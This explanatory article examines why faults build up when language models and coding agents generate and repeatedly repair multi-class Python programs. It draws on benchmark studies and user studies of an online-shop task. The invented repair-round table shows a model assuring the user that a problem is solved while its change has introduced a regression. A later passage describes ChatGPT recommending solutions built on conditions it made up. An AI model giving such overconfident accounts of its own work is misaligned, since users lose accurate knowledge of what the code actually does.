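# Why faults accumulate in multi-class programs generated iteratively by a language model, and how human reviewers detect them

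## What is a multi-class program, and how is one built by repeated prompting?

A multi-class program consists of several units of code, called classes, that call one another or share data. Web shops, booking systems and much other business software have this form. Many people now build such programs by prompting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They describe what they want, run the code the model produces, report what goes wrong and ask for a repair. Even a modest-sized program can take dozens of these repair rounds.

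The rounds of prompting remove some faults, but some rounds add new ones. A shop program can take orders correctly in a demonstration and still charge the wrong total for an unusual basket, and the model's output may not include a warning about the problem. Someone then has to find the fault by reading and testing the code, which is harder when the fault is in how two classes interact than when it is inside one class.

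### The parts of an online shop

An example of a multi-class program is the small online shop that Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, set as a task in a user study of people who program by prompting. It has five classes and 14 methods in total, which is very small by professional standards but still large enough to cause real problems.

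A class groups data with the functions, called methods, that act on it. In the shop, `Product` holds a name, a price and a description. `ShoppingCart` holds the items a customer has picked so far, and its methods `add_to_cart()` and `view_cart()` add items and list them. `User` holds a customer's account, and `Order` records a purchase. `EcommerceApp` uses the other four classes to register users, list products, process checkouts and track orders.

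A method's contract is everything that other code may assume about it: its name, its parameters (the values it takes), the value it returns, the errors it can raise and its effects. The shop's specification gives the contract of `checkout()`, the `EcommerceApp` method that turns a cart into an order. The method takes a username, an address and a payment method, and returns the order's ID number if the checkout succeeds or -1 if it does not. It raises a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unacceptable value, if any of the three inputs is invalid. An address, for example, must have between 1 and 100 characters. Code that calls `checkout()` therefore has to handle both a return value of -1 and a `ValueError`.

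Without its input checks and the payment itself, `checkout()` could look like this:

```python
class EcommerceApp:
    def checkout(self, username, address, payment_method):
        user = self.users[username]             # User
        items = user.cart.view_cart()           # ShoppingCart
        total = sum(product.price * quantity    # Product
                    for product, quantity in items)
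        order = Order(items, total, address)    # Order
        self.orders[order.order_id] = order
        return order.order_id
```

The notes on the right name the class that each line depends on. A dependency is a place where one class relies on the name, data or behaviour of another. If someone renames `view_cart()` in `ShoppingCart`, the line that calls it here fails, although nobody has touched `EcommerceApp`. If someone stores prices as text instead of numbers, the sum fails. A change in behaviour can be harder to notice. If `view_cart()` starts to leave out items that are not in stock, every name and type still matches and the program runs without an error, but customers receive orders with items missing.

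Programmers check contracts with tests. A test is short code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might register a customer, put two laptops in the cart, check out, and verify that the program returns an order ID. Hyun and colleagues wrote 128 tests for the shop, covering ordinary use, edge cases, and invalid input. A program's pass rate is the share of tests it passes.

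A fault is a defect, or bug, in the code. A failure is the wrong behaviour someone sees when the program runs, and it can appear far from the fault that causes it. Suppose the model writes `Order(user.cart, total, address)` where the code above has `Order(items, total, address)`. Hyun and colleagues saw ChatGPT, in versions between GPT-3.5 and o1, make this kind of mistake, passing a whole `ShoppingCart` where `Order` needs a list. Python does not check the type at that point. If `Order` merely stores what it receives, `checkout()` finishes and returns an order ID, as its contract requires. The failure comes later, perhaps when the customer looks up the order and a method of `Order` tries to loop over the items. Someone who reads only `Order` will find nothing wrong, and someone who reads only `checkout()` probably won't either, unless they remember what `Order` takes. A fault that a reader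 can recognise only by looking in several places is called a delocalised fault.

### One repair round, step by step

The round below is invented, but it starts from that real mistake. The user works in a chat window and runs a few tests on their own computer.

| Step | What the user sees | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification | Their own description of the five classes | The gaps in the description, which the model will fill with guesses |
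| 2. Generated code | Five classes that look plausible | The wrong value in `checkout()`, unless the user compares it with `Order` |
| 3. Test run | The checkout test passes and the order-tracking test fails | Anything that no test tries, such as an address of 101 characters |
| 4. Failure message | `TypeError: 'ShoppingCart' object is not iterable`, with a line number in `Order` | The line in `checkout()` that passed the cart; it ran earlier, so the message does not list it |
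| 5. Prompt | The message and the code of `Order`, which the user pastes into the chat | How far the model takes account of the other four classes, further up in the conversation |
| 6. Changed code | A new `Order` that calls `view_cart()` on whatever it receives, and an assurance that the problem is solved | Every other place that creates an `Order` from a plain list |
| 7. New run | The order-tracking test passes | Another test, which creates an `Order` from a list and used to pass, would now fail |

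The last row contains a regression, which is something that worked before a change but not after it. A user who reruns only the test that had failed will miss the regression and reasonably think the round succeeded.

Suppose the user does rerun everything, sees the new failure and starts another round. The model might restore the old `Order` and correct the line in `checkout()`, which is the right repair. Or it might make `Order` accept either a list or a cart and check which one it was given. All the tests pass either way, so a user who relies on test results cannot tell the right repair from the clumsy one.

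### By hand in a chat, or with a coding agent

In 2026 people run this loop in two ways. The first uses a chat assistant. A person copies code out of the chat and failure messages back into it, and decides which classes to show the model and which tests to rerun. The copying can introduce faults. Some participants in the shop study pasted in only part of an answer and left out the lines that set up its data, which created a fault that the model's full answer did not have.

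A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and repeats repair rounds with little human input. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) recounts that earlier assistants only suggested lines inside the editor for the programmer to accept or reject, whereas agents can work on the full code base. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides its agent's work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent carries out every step in the table from the first test run to the last by itself, and decides how often to repeat them. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something it "believes works". The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or that it needs more context.

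The user then receives a diff, the list of lines that the change adds, removes or alters, usually with a short summary. On a shared code base, the diff often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it. The failed attempts are in the session log. An agent has advantages over copying by hand because it can search the whole program for places that create an `Order` and rerun every test after every edit, so it would have a good chance of catching the regression in the table. It has no such advantage with the 101-character address if neither it nor the user thinks to test that case.

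*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them using Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. As of September 2026, the logs contain some 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command), or about nine actions per prompt. Agents typically began by reading and searching, then moved on to edits and build commands. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in roughly 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its output on about half of their prompts. People therefore still ask for repairs, but the agent now goes through its own rounds of repair between their requests, and the person who asks for a correction may know little about how many attempts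 came before.

Both forms are widely used. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of the AI users who answered work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. Respondents could choose several kinds of tool, and at least 29% must use both. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports much higher agent use, with 90% of professional developers using one at work at least weekly in May–July 2026 and 68% daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers and applied regional quotas and weighting, so its figure is probably the better guide to the profession, although the company sells coding agents.

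Developers can use an agent every week without leaving everything to it. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers in the same survey said agents had written, on average, about 47% of their previous month's code outright. Only about 22% let agents write more than four fifths of it.

No survey cited here measures the number of repair rounds, and someone who ticks "chatbot" may only be asking it questions. The figures also largely omit people who cannot program but get a model to build something for them, though they may well depend most on the chat loop. Professional practice has also changed quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. Research takes longer than that to design, run and publish, so findings about people who copy code to and from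 a chat describe a way of working that many professionals have since abandoned or combined with agents.

### Three ways to end up with a faulty program

After thirty rounds of prompting, a program may still contain faults from the first version. If `checkout()` wrongly accepts a 101-character address and no test tries one, no failure appears, so nobody reports the fault or prompts the model to fix it.

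Repairs can add new faults, as with the changed `Order` in the table. Hyun and colleagues describe another example, in which ChatGPT was repairing several classes together. It moved `add_to_cart()` from `ShoppingCart` to `User`, then gave `ShoppingCart` a new method, `add_items()`, to do similar work. Any code that still calls `add_to_cart()` on a cart will fail.

The structure of the code can also get worse while every test passes. An `Order` that accepts both a list and a cart may contain no fault today, but the next person or model to change it must keep both cases in mind, and anyone who knows of only one is likely to break the other. After a few dozen such repairs, small changes become risky.

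Evidence about one of these problems is of little use in judging the other two. Suppose the shop has ten faults after thirty rounds. The first version may have had the same ten, which no repair ever reached, or it may have had forty, of which the repairs removed 38 while adding eight new ones. The final count is the same in both cases, but the user should respond differently. In the first case, the user needs tests that reach the old faults, and further rounds may then help. In the second, every further round risks adding faults, so the user needs to check what each repair has changed.

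In research, too, testing only the first version measures only the faults a program starts with. To find the faults that repairs add, researchers have to run the same tests before and after each round and look for tests that passed before and now fail. Neither method detects structural decay, which requires extending one program over a long time and checking whether later changes go wrong more often than early ones.

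## How many faults does the first version contain, and of what kind?

Finding every fault in a program is slow, so researchers usually give a model a specification, run tests on its first answer and judge that version by its pass rate. In a 2026 test of five models on single classes, the best model got fewer than half of the classes entirely right, although more than four fifths of its methods worked. Models did worse on classes from real projects, and older models writing whole projects passed almost none of the tests.

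### Single classes

This line of testing began with ClassEval, which Xueying Du and colleagues published in 2023. Earlier benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, mostly covered single functions. ClassEval has 100 hand-written Python classes with about five methods each. According to *OPENCLASSGEN* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2026), GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 37% right when it wrote each class in one go.

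Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ClassEval-Pro*, made the tasks larger and newer. They collected Python classes from GitHub repositories created since January 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and merged them into 300 new ones. One task joins a class that builds database queries to a class that manages a game player's inventory. The merged classes average about nine methods and 118 lines. The model receives a skeleton listing each method with its parameters and a description, and fills in the code. Each task is still a single class, so its dependencies run between methods, and these can break in much the same way as the dependency of `checkout()` on `Order`.

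Alibaba's Qwen3-480B was the best model at writing a whole class in one pass. On the first attempt, 45.6% of its classes and 84.2% of its individual methods passed every test. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro came within a percentage point of it on whole classes, while GPT-5.1 scored only 27.9%. This is odd, since a far smaller Qwen model scored 40.5%, and it may reflect the set-up as much as the model's ability. Luck also plays a part, as Gemini-2.5-Pro got at least one class fully right for 62.7% of the tasks when given five attempts at each, up from 44.7% with one.

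Some failures may not be faults. A language model wrote the tests and the reference solutions, and although other models and human experts checked them, a program can still fail because a test requires one reading of an ambiguous description. These rates are also for models from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones.

### The gap between methods and classes

A class passes only if all its methods do, so the class-level pass rate (45.6%) would be lower than the method-level rate (84.2%) even if the methods had nothing to do with one another. The gap alone therefore can't establish Chen and colleagues' interpretation that models write good methods but fail to make them work together.

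Suppose that each of nine methods works with a probability of 0.842, whatever happens to the other eight. The chance that all nine work is

0.842⁹ ≈ 0.21

If failures were independent, about 21% of classes would pass. The observed rate is more than twice that. The gap is therefore smaller than independent failures would produce, and poor coordination is not needed to explain it.

The failures must therefore cluster. On average a class has about one and a half failing methods, but 45.6% of classes have none, which leaves between two and three for each class that fails. Some tasks may be harder than others, or one fault may often break several methods at once, as when the constructor, the method that sets up a new object, stores a value under the wrong name. The second explanation is a failure of coordination, so the multiplication doesn't rule out such failures either, and someone has to read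 the code to find out what went wrong.

### What 500 failed classes had wrong with them

Three annotators with experience in Python did so for 500 failed classes in which at least one method worked. They recorded the most direct cause of each failure:

| Kind of fault | Share of failures | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 56.2% | The code runs but does the wrong thing |
| Dependency | 38.0% | A field, method or library that the code relies on is missing or does not match |
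| Integration | 2.6% | Methods that look right separately do not work together |
| Other | 2.6% | Mainly behaviour that the specification never mentioned |
| Syntax | 0.6% | Invalid low-level code, such as a name that does not exist |

One of the dependency faults concerns `base_select()`, a method that reads from a database table. It should take two optional values and get the table from the object's own data. The model added a third parameter. In outline:

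```python
# Specification: the table comes from self._context_table
def base_select(self, fields=None, condition=None): ...

# Generated code: the caller has to supply the table
def base_select(self, table, fields=None, condition=None): ...
```

The body of the new method is reasonable enough, but code that calls `base_select()` without arguments now fails. A call that passes a list of fields as the first argument is arguably worse, because Python will treat the list as the table and the error will only appear later, when something else fails.

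In another class, the constructor stores a session's identifier as `self._session_id`, but a different method reads `self.session_id`. The missing underscore stops the program with an `AttributeError`, Python's error for an object that has no field or method of that name. Like the previous fault, this one is delocalised, so a reader who sees only the method that reads `self.session_id` has no reason to object to it.

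The annotations are better evidence than the gap, but they support a weaker conclusion than Chen and colleagues' claim that coordination between methods is the core bottleneck. Dependency and integration faults make up about 41% of the failures, and some of these, such as a missing import of a Python standard library, have little to do with other methods. The largest group is logic faults, many of which sit inside one method. In one example, a generated method did not handle the case of an offline user and reported success when it should have refused.

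The boundary between logic faults and coordination faults is not always clear, though. In another class, the model raised a `ValueError` where the specification called for a `KeyError`. The annotators counted this as a logic fault, but it also breaks the method's contract, and a caller written to handle a `KeyError` won't catch the error. Coordination probably accounts for a large minority of the faults in partly working classes, and mistakes about what a method should do for most of the rest.

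### The order in which the model writes the methods

Chen and colleagues also varied how the models wrote each class. The table gives the percentage of classes that passed every test on the first attempt.

| Order | How the model works | Qwen3-480B | Kimi-K2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Writes the whole class in one pass | 45.6 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 27.9 |
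| Incremental | Writes one method at a time, in the order of the skeleton, and sees the earlier ones | 37.9 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 |
| Compositional | Writes each piece without seeing the others | 13.5 | 21.7 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 17.7 |
| Bottom-up | Starts with the methods that others depend on | 46.3 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 37.3 |
| Top-down | Starts with the methods that depend on others | 45.3 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 34.7 |

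Every model did worst with the compositional order. Asking for each class of a shop program in a separate chat, without showing the model the other classes, is quite similar. None of the other orders was best for every model. Bottom-up writing raised GPT-5.1's score by 9.4 points and lowered Kimi-K2's by 13.6.

Dependency faults made up 53% of the annotated failures in the incremental order, the largest share of any approach, compared with 44% for whole classes written in one pass. This is probably because early methods determine details that later methods have to use, such as the names of shared fields. If a later method needs something different, the model can't go back and change them. Bottom-up and top-down writing also proceed in steps, but they begin with an analysis of which methods call one another and which data they share.

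The 100 failures for each order came from the model that did best with that order, so a difference between two orders may really be a difference between two models. The incremental and top-down orders are the fairest pair to compare because, judging by the pass rates, Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best model for both. Dependency faults drop from 53% of failures in the incremental order to at most 28% in the top-down order, but logic faults reach 63% in the top-down order, and the pass rate is only three points higher. Some of those logic faults may also have been present in the incremental programs, because the annotators recorded one cause per class, and a dependency fault that stopped the program early could have hidden them.

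Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, divided the work on ClassEval's tasks among copies of a model that acted as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. This also exchanged one kind of fault for another, making missing code rarer and wrong behaviour more common. The rate of fully correct classes fell by 37.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 39.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, and rose by 9.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models were small or older, and the results are not purely about first versions because the process allowed up to three rounds of bug fixing. Still, the results give little reason to think that more structure alone will remove faults.

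### Classes from real projects

ClassEval-Pro leaves out classes that need anything beyond Python's standard library. Real classes usually depend on other parts of their project. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, took 400 classes from open-source projects, a set they call RealClassEval, and gave the skeletons to seven models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The models passed 25–34% of the tests. On ClassEval the same models passed 84–89%. (These are shares of tests, so they are not comparable with the 45.6% of whole classes above.)

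The kinds of failure also differed. On ClassEval, 72% were assertion errors, meaning the code ran but gave the wrong answer. On the real classes, 46–49% were attribute errors, like the one with the session identifier, and another 22–24% were type errors, which arise when code uses a value of the wrong type or calls a method with the wrong arguments. None of the failures was a syntax error.

Missing information about other classes probably does not fully explain the gap with ClassEval. The models were given only the skeleton of one class and no information about what the objects around it could do. Rahman and colleagues separated classes that depend heavily on others from classes that hardly do, and the gap was slightly larger in the first group but persisted in both. Full documentation also helped little, adding at most about three points over none.

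The tests are a weaker point. A program generated them, and they reached only 59% of the branches in the real classes, compared with 93% in ClassEval. Some also check details such as an object's exact type. An agent that can open the other files would probably do much better than 25–34%.

Other models also had low pass rates. In *OPENCLASSGEN*, Rahman and colleagues collected 324,843 real Python classes and tested three more models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, on 300 of them. The generated code passed 33% of its tests on average. The tests were again machine-generated, and the models again could not see the project. The same code scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the human original. Code can therefore look very much like a competent programmer's work and still fail two thirds of its tests, so a reviewer who only skims it can easily miss the faults.

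### Whole projects

Tests of programs with several classes are less common. *JavaBench* (Cao, 2024) uses four Java projects from university coursework, with 106 classes in total. On average, 282 undergraduates passed 91% of the tests, which is a high baseline for comparison. Cao also suggests that method signatures (names, parameters and return types) may be the best compromise when choosing what context to show a model. That fits the faults above, many of which are mismatched names or parameters. The Java compiler would reject both the extra parameter and the misspelt field before the program ran, whereas Python doesn't detect them until the line is executed.

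Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write 18 real Python projects, averaging about 13 files and 2,400 lines, from their requirements and design documents. In their system, ProjectGen, a model designs the architecture, writes a skeleton and then fills in the code, with checks and repairs at each stage. They also ran the system without the repairs to measure their effect, and the code from that run is the closest to a first version. It passed 38 of the 3,348 tests with DeepSeek-V3 and 25 with GPT-4o, or about 1%. On ten much smaller projects, averaging two files, code produced the same way passed about 27% and 26% of the tests, respectively. Both models date from 2024, so the 1% is not a measure of what current models can do.

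Even for those models, the 1% figure is a poor measure of how many faults there were. With repairs, GPT-4o's total rose to 310 passed tests, but 285 of them came from one project that had previously passed none. Thirteen of the 18 projects passed no tests with any model or method that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Import errors help explain such jumps. A Python file usually begins by importing names from other files. If one of those names doesn't exist, Python stops there, and every test that needs the file fails. One misspelt name can therefore fail hundreds of tests and hide faults further down the file, because that code never runs. Zhao and colleagues found that import errors made up most of the errors in DeepSeek-V3's larger projects and none of those in its small ones. They counted the errors after the repair rounds, so repairs may have introduced some of them. They also point out that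 each round typically reported only the first error, so later ones remained when the rounds ended.

A coding agent that runs its own code can fix many import, attribute and type errors before the user sees the first version, because Python reports them as soon as the faulty line runs. A forgotten case, such as the offline user, produces no error message, so it is more likely to remain.

Some faults don't show up in pass rates. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies published up to June 2026. The studies most often reported functional faults, where the program does the wrong thing, and what the survey calls stability faults, which include crashes in unusual conditions, slow code and code that is hard to maintain. A shop program that takes ten seconds to list its products, or that calculates the same discount in four places, can pass every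 test of its output. Users will notice the slow page, but the repeated calculation may go unnoticed until the discount changes and a repair updates only three of the four places.

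## What happens when people repair a multi-class program by prompting?

How people prompt partly determines how many of the first version's faults remain after repairs. Twenty-four programmers spent 70 minutes building the five-class online shop with ChatGPT, using models from GPT-3.5 to o1. The best program passed 121 of the 128 tests, and the worst passed 16. Newer coding agents can work with far fewer prompts, but their programs still contain faults that people need to find.

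### Seventy minutes with ChatGPT

For a user study that first appeared in August 2025, Hyun and colleagues recruited 36 people with at least two years of Python experience. Half were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students or practitioners. Half of the participants used free versions of ChatGPT, with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the other half used paid versions, with GPT-4o or o1.

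Twelve participants solved five single-function puzzles from the practice websites LeetCode and HackerRank. The other 24 started with the shop program and were given a design document, skeleton code and tests they could run at any time. Anyone who passed 121 of the shop's tests could move on to a second program, a home gym app with seven classes and 100 tests. Participants could edit code by hand only after three requests about the same problem had failed, so they did nearly all the repair work through the chat.

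Each participant also had to use one of four prompt templates. With Few-Shot, participants gave ChatGPT two example requests, each with a good answer. With Reflection, they asked it to explain its reasoning and revise its answer after feedback. With Alternative Approach, ChatGPT offered several solutions, and with Cognitive Verifier, it split the question into smaller ones for the user to answer first.

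Ten of the twelve people who worked on single functions ended up with code that passed every test, and the other two had code that passed 90% and 92% of them. On the multi-class programs, the best score was 121 of 228 tests, or 53%, and the averages for the four templates were between 32% and 48%. ChatGPT seems to have been able to write single functions reliably, but not complete multi-class programs.

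Most of that impression comes from the scoring. Hyun and colleagues counted all 228 tests for everyone, including the gym's 100 tests, which participants couldn't attempt until they had nearly finished the shop. The top score of 121 is exactly the number needed to unlock the gym, so nobody can have passed a single gym test. Dividing by the shop's 128 tests gives a fairer picture (the figures are approximate, because they start from rounded averages):

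| Template | Average share of all 228 tests | Average share of the shop's 128 tests | Lowest and highest share for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-Shot | 48% | 85% | 73–93% |
| Reflection | 33% | 59% | 20–95% |
| Alternative Approach | 33% | 59% | 13–85% |
| Cognitive Verifier | 32% | 57% | 28–69% |

The shop was still harder than the single functions, where every template averaged at least 97%. People with single functions needed fewer than 20 requests for all five puzzles, while those with the multi-class programs sent about 52 on average. But many of them had a largely working shop when time ran out, and some would probably have finished it with another hour.

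They also had 128 ready-made tests to show them what was failing, and most people who program by prompting have nothing of the kind.

### What the top quarter did differently

The top quarter of the multi-class group was only six people. Hyun and colleagues compared them with the other 18, and also compared the templates and the ways people explained the task to ChatGPT. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

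| What differed | Finding | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The top six spent about 17 minutes generating code and 50 repairing it; most others spent about half their time on each | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Model | All of the top six used a paid version | Yes (p = 0.001), although the scores of paid and free users as a whole did not differ significantly |
| Template | Few-Shot users passed more tests than the other groups | Yes against Alternative Approach (p = 0.02) and Cognitive Verifier (p = 0.0005), no against Reflection |
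| Explanation | Eight people who pasted the specification and added their own explanation passed 96 tests on average; eight who only pasted passed 77 | No |
| Context for repairs | Most of the top six, and ten of the top twelve, gave ChatGPT test code rather than the design document | No test reported |

The top six users' individual times for generating code average closer to 20 minutes than the reported 17. The p-value of 0.0005 also looks wrong. There are 924 ways to split twelve people into two groups of six, so a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 2/924, or about 0.002. The difference between the groups is still clear enough, since the worst Few-Shot user did better than the best Cognitive Verifier user.

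It's less clear that the Few-Shot template caused it, because one of the template's two examples showed part of the solution to the task, including a compact description of a class that other classes depend on. Few-Shot users therefore started with useful information that the others had to supply themselves.

The result about time is also hard to interpret. Someone whose first version comes out well can move on to repairs sooner, so a long repair phase may be a result of good progress rather than its cause. All of the top six had paid models, and six people are too few to separate the effect of their habits from the effect of a better model. Hyun and colleagues call their wider analysis of 15 features exploratory. They calculate that comparing two groups of nine people would reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.4 standard deviations. Only six people per template worked on the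 shop.

Giving the model test code is still sensible, although no significance test supports it. A failing test contains the exact call and the expected result, whereas with a design document the model must work out which sentence the code violates. The participant in fifth place asked ChatGPT to list the failed tests, then went through them one at a time, pasting in the failure message, the test code and the class concerned.

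People's own explanations seem to help when they add to the specification but hurt when they replace it. In the exploratory analysis, participants who had solved more algorithm puzzles in the past two years did slightly worse. Hyun and colleagues don't think skill was the problem. Many of these participants described the requirements in their own words when they generated the first version, and left out details that ChatGPT then invented. Pasting the specification during the repairs often came too late, because ChatGPT had trouble fixing code already built around the invented details.

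### Where the faults of the first version came from

Hyun and colleagues recorded 791 errors in the participants' programs. They excluded 116 caused by code not yet written and sorted the other 675 into 29 categories, using the chat logs and screen recordings to trace each one's source. Their table of runtime errors (those that stop the program with an error message) adds up to 430, not the 420 they state, so the total used here is 685 rather than 675.

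| Origin | Errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 99 | Giving the limits for a text as "1 or 50" instead of "1 to 50" |
| The user left something out and the model guessed | 223 | Wrong limits on numbers, or no error for invalid input |
| The model had the information and still got it wrong | 253 | An email check that mishandles capital letters, or IDs that start at 1 instead of 0 |

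The remaining 110 errors belong to five categories of faults that repairs created and three categories with no stated origin. (One of the five, a changed order of parameters, also appears in the study among the cases of missing information.)

These are closer to counts of failures than of faults. The "1 or 50" slip was one participant's mistake, yet it seems to account for all 13 errors in its category. A fault therefore adds more to the counts when more tests exercise it. Dividing the 791 errors by the 6,336 tests that the study says participants ran would also be a mistake, because that total includes everyone's full set of tests once, even the gym tests that almost nobody reached. Three of the researchers reviewed each error and agreed on a label, but they kept no record of how often they disagreed at first.

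The study attributes the errors in the first two rows, and about half of all errors, to the user. That seems harsh for the 223 cases in which the model guessed at missing information, because it could have generated a question instead. But questions didn't always help. The Cognitive Verifier template made ChatGPT generate questions, including whether certain fields should be immutable, meaning that the program can't change them after creating the object. Participants answered incorrectly, and 70 errors followed.

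Choosing between several solutions also caused problems. When ChatGPT produced three versions in response to the Alternative Approach template, it often applied the user's detailed requirements only to the first and made up conditions for the others. It then tended to recommend the second or third, and participants generally took the advice.

By a rough count, nearly half of the errors concern checks on values, such as a missing limit, a wrong limit or an "or" that should have been an "and". Many of these faults involve only one method. Similarly, logic faults were the largest group among the 500 failed classes from ClassEval-Pro, though the share of value-check errors here partly reflects how many of the tests use invalid input.

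The clearest multi-class fault accounts for 82 errors. ChatGPT was supposed to use a class that it had already written, but created an ad hoc list or dictionary instead. In `EcommerceApp`, the mistake might look like this:

```python
# Specification: the shop's list holds Product objects
self.products.append(Product(name, price, description))

# Generated code: a dictionary takes the place of the class
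self.products.append({"name": name, "price": price})
```

The second version looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't read `Product`, but a dictionary has no `price` attribute, so code elsewhere that uses `product.price` will fail. If `Product` rejects negative prices, the dictionary also bypasses that check, and the shop accepts a laptop priced at -100 dollars without an error message.

In 16 of the 82 cases, the user had not included the other classes in the prompt, although ChatGPT had written them earlier in the same chat. In the other 66, the prompt contained everything the model needed. Hyun and colleagues suspect it contained too much, since these errors appeared when people pasted in the whole design document and asked for `EcommerceApp`. They didn't test this, but if they're right, the best context is probably a short list of the methods of each class that the new code depends on, with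 their parameters and return types. Cao recommends the same for Java projects.

### Newer models and coding agents

Agents can sharply reduce the number of prompts needed. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) used three code editors with built-in agents (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf) to build five web applications, three times each, with Claude Sonnet 3.5. They ran a fixed series of checks on each version and sent the agent a list of all the problems they found. Every project passed after an average of 1.1 to 1.7 corrective prompts, depending on the editor.

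That is far fewer than 52 requests, but the comparison favors the agents, because one prompt may cover several of an agent's own repair rounds. The researchers also reported every problem they found in a single message, whereas an ordinary user reports whatever they happen to notice. Checking each project took about 12 minutes, roughly as long as the agents needed to write it. Failures that printed an error message were much easier to report, because Marceca and colleagues could forward the message. If a button did nothing, they had to investigate before they could describe the problem usefully.

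Code that passed the checks could still contain faults. In the most complex application, a system for running background jobs, an analysis tool flagged an average of 4 to 12 reliability problems per project in the finished server code.

Marceca and colleagues rebuilt the simplest application, a note manager, in January 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the three editors needed no corrections, and the third needed 0.33 on average, compared with 1.7 to 3.3 the year before. Regressions fell from eight to none. The editors had also improved, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement, and a note manager is a very familiar task for an agent.

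Less familiar requests still cause failures with newer models. *FlowCheck* (2026) describes four applications built with each of Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial app builder. Each system followed a fixed script of prompts to create each application, add a feature, restructure the code and change a feature. Manual checks against expectations written in advance found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. The script had no repair stage, so a user would have had to notice and report these failures.

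Repairing existing software is different again, because the person may know the code better than the agent does. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The developers dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and solved 16 of the other 29. They averaged about eight prompts per issue, and half of their prompts for code changes were to refine something the agent had already written.

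The developers succeeded on 83% of issues when they gave the agent one part at a time, but on only 38% when they handed over the whole issue. They solved 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent information that it couldn't have gotten from the issue or the failure messages, compared with 2 of the 7 others. This fits the shop study, where people's own explanations seemed to help. But the developers chose how to work, and they may have split up the issues that they already understood best. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small.

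Many people start with much less information than that. In *Give me the code*, Alves and Cipriano (2024) analysed chat logs from 69 first-year students who used ChatGPT for part of a larger programming project in 2022/23. About 82% of the first prompts included none of the project's rules, and 93% of the requests for code left out the name, parameters and return type of the function they needed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which experienced developers also rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went.

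An agent can find some of the missing details in the code, such as the fields of `Product`, but not a rule that exists only in the user's head.

People's accounts of prompting are more positive than the experimental results. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviews blog posts and similar sources about vibe coding, or building software by prompting without paying much attention to the code. Of 132 descriptions of the experience, 64% were about quick success, 13% about repeated attempts to get a prompt right, and 11% about programs that broke down or were abandoned. People probably write about their successes more often than about unfinished programs. In a survey described in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), both beginners and experienced programmers agreed that prompting again is common, and that code can look correct but behave wrongly when it runs.

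Knowing how to program still seems to help, even for people who never see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small graphical applications purely by prompting and trying out the result, in a tool that the researchers had tested with Claude Sonnet 4. Success correlated at 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with writing skill, so they account for about 15% and 8% of the variation respectively. The sample was larger than in the shop study and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so this is better evidence about skill than the odd result for algorithm puzzles.

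With an agent, though, a good result may hide how little the user understands. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe in three files. Some used a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot with the same model, which couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent users sent half as many prompts (about 6, compared with 12) and produced more accurate programs. Novices with the agent did as well as experts.

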